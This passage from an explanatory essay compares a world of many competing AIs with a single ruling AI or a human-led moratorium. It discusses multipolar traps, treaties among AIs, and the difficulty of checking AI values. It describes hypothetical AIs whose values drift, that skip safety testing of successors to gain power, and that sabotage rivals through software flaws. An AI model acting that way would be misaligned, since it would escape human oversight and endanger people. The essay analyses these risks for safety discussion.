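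History is also a better guide to human rulers than to AIs. A dictator grows old, needs the help of many other people, and may have wanted power for its own sake. A ruling AI might have none of these traits, which makes a good one easier to imagine than a good dictator, but a bad one harder to remove.

### The case for a single authority

Even a peaceful world of many AIs could lose what they value if they had to keep competing. Suppose ten AIs each set aside a tenth of their land for forests, which they all like. One AI clears its forest to build more power stations and starts to pull ahead, so the others clear theirs to keep up. They end up with the same relative strength as before, but no forests. Writers on AI call this a multipolar trap. None of the ten wanted this result, but any AI that kept its forest while the others cleared theirs would have fallen behind.

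In *Meditations on Moloch*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2014) argues that such competition will gradually destroy everything humans care about, including art, love and philosophy. He acknowledges that perfect coordination from above risks producing a Stalin, but thinks the only permanent escape is to put a "Gardener", a superintelligence that optimises for human values, in charge of the universe.

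*Slaying Alexander's Moloch* replies that Alexander is too pessimistic because he seems to assume that everyone is completely selfish. It argues that kindness may win even if people are 95% selfish.

A little concern for others can make a large difference in a large group. Suppose that an AI loses 1 unit of value by helping to protect a shared resource, and that its help gives each of 100 AIs, including itself, 0.2 units. A selfish AI would lose 1 unit to gain 0.2, so it refuses. If it instead gives every other AI's benefit 5% as much weight as its own, contributing is worth 0.2 + 0.05 × 99 × 0.2, or about 1.2 units. This is more than the 1 unit it loses, so it contributes.

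But contributors still end up with fewer resources than the rest, so selection would again favour the selfish AIs. A little kindness can start cooperation, but there must also be rules that keep kind members from ending up with less than the others.

A multipolar singleton is supposed to provide such rules. The ten AIs could agree to protect their forests and punish any member that cleared one. Alexander's argument is strongest against a world where nobody can enforce such agreements. To extend it to a multipolar singleton, he would have to show that a group of AIs cannot do the Gardener's job.

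A committee might fail at the parts of its job that are hard to measure. Inspectors can count forests and power stations, but checking whether an AI still has its original values is much harder. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* warns that AIs would keep changing their opinions as they learned from one another. Even if the changes were random, nearly all of them would take the AIs further from human values, because far more sets of values are bad for humans than good.

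Caution about such changes could be a disadvantage. An AI that cares what its successors value has to test each new design thoroughly, while one that only wants powerful successors can skip many of those tests and improve faster. To protect the careful AIs, the treaty would have to make every member test its successors equally thoroughly, even though the members would disagree about what makes a good successor.

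A ruling AI could take as long as it liked over these tests, since no rival would overtake it. Its own copies and departments might still compete for resources and diverge, but it could slow them all down without negotiating.

Some people who favour a single authority want humans to be in charge of it. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* describes a hopeful scenario in which the first people with a superhuman AI declare a worldwide moratorium on building others, use their AI to enforce it, and share the benefits widely. This could prevent both a war between AIs and the slow loss of human values. But the rest of the world would have to trust these people, and rival states might attack before the moratorium began.

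People working on AI safety may be unintentionally helping to decide between these futures. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* points out that many measures that protect against a misaligned AI also protect misaligned AIs from an aligned one. If engineers fix the software flaws a dangerous AI could use to sabotage its rivals, an aligned AI can't use those flaws to disarm dangerous rivals either. Better defences therefore make a world of many AIs more likely, whether or not that world is preferable.
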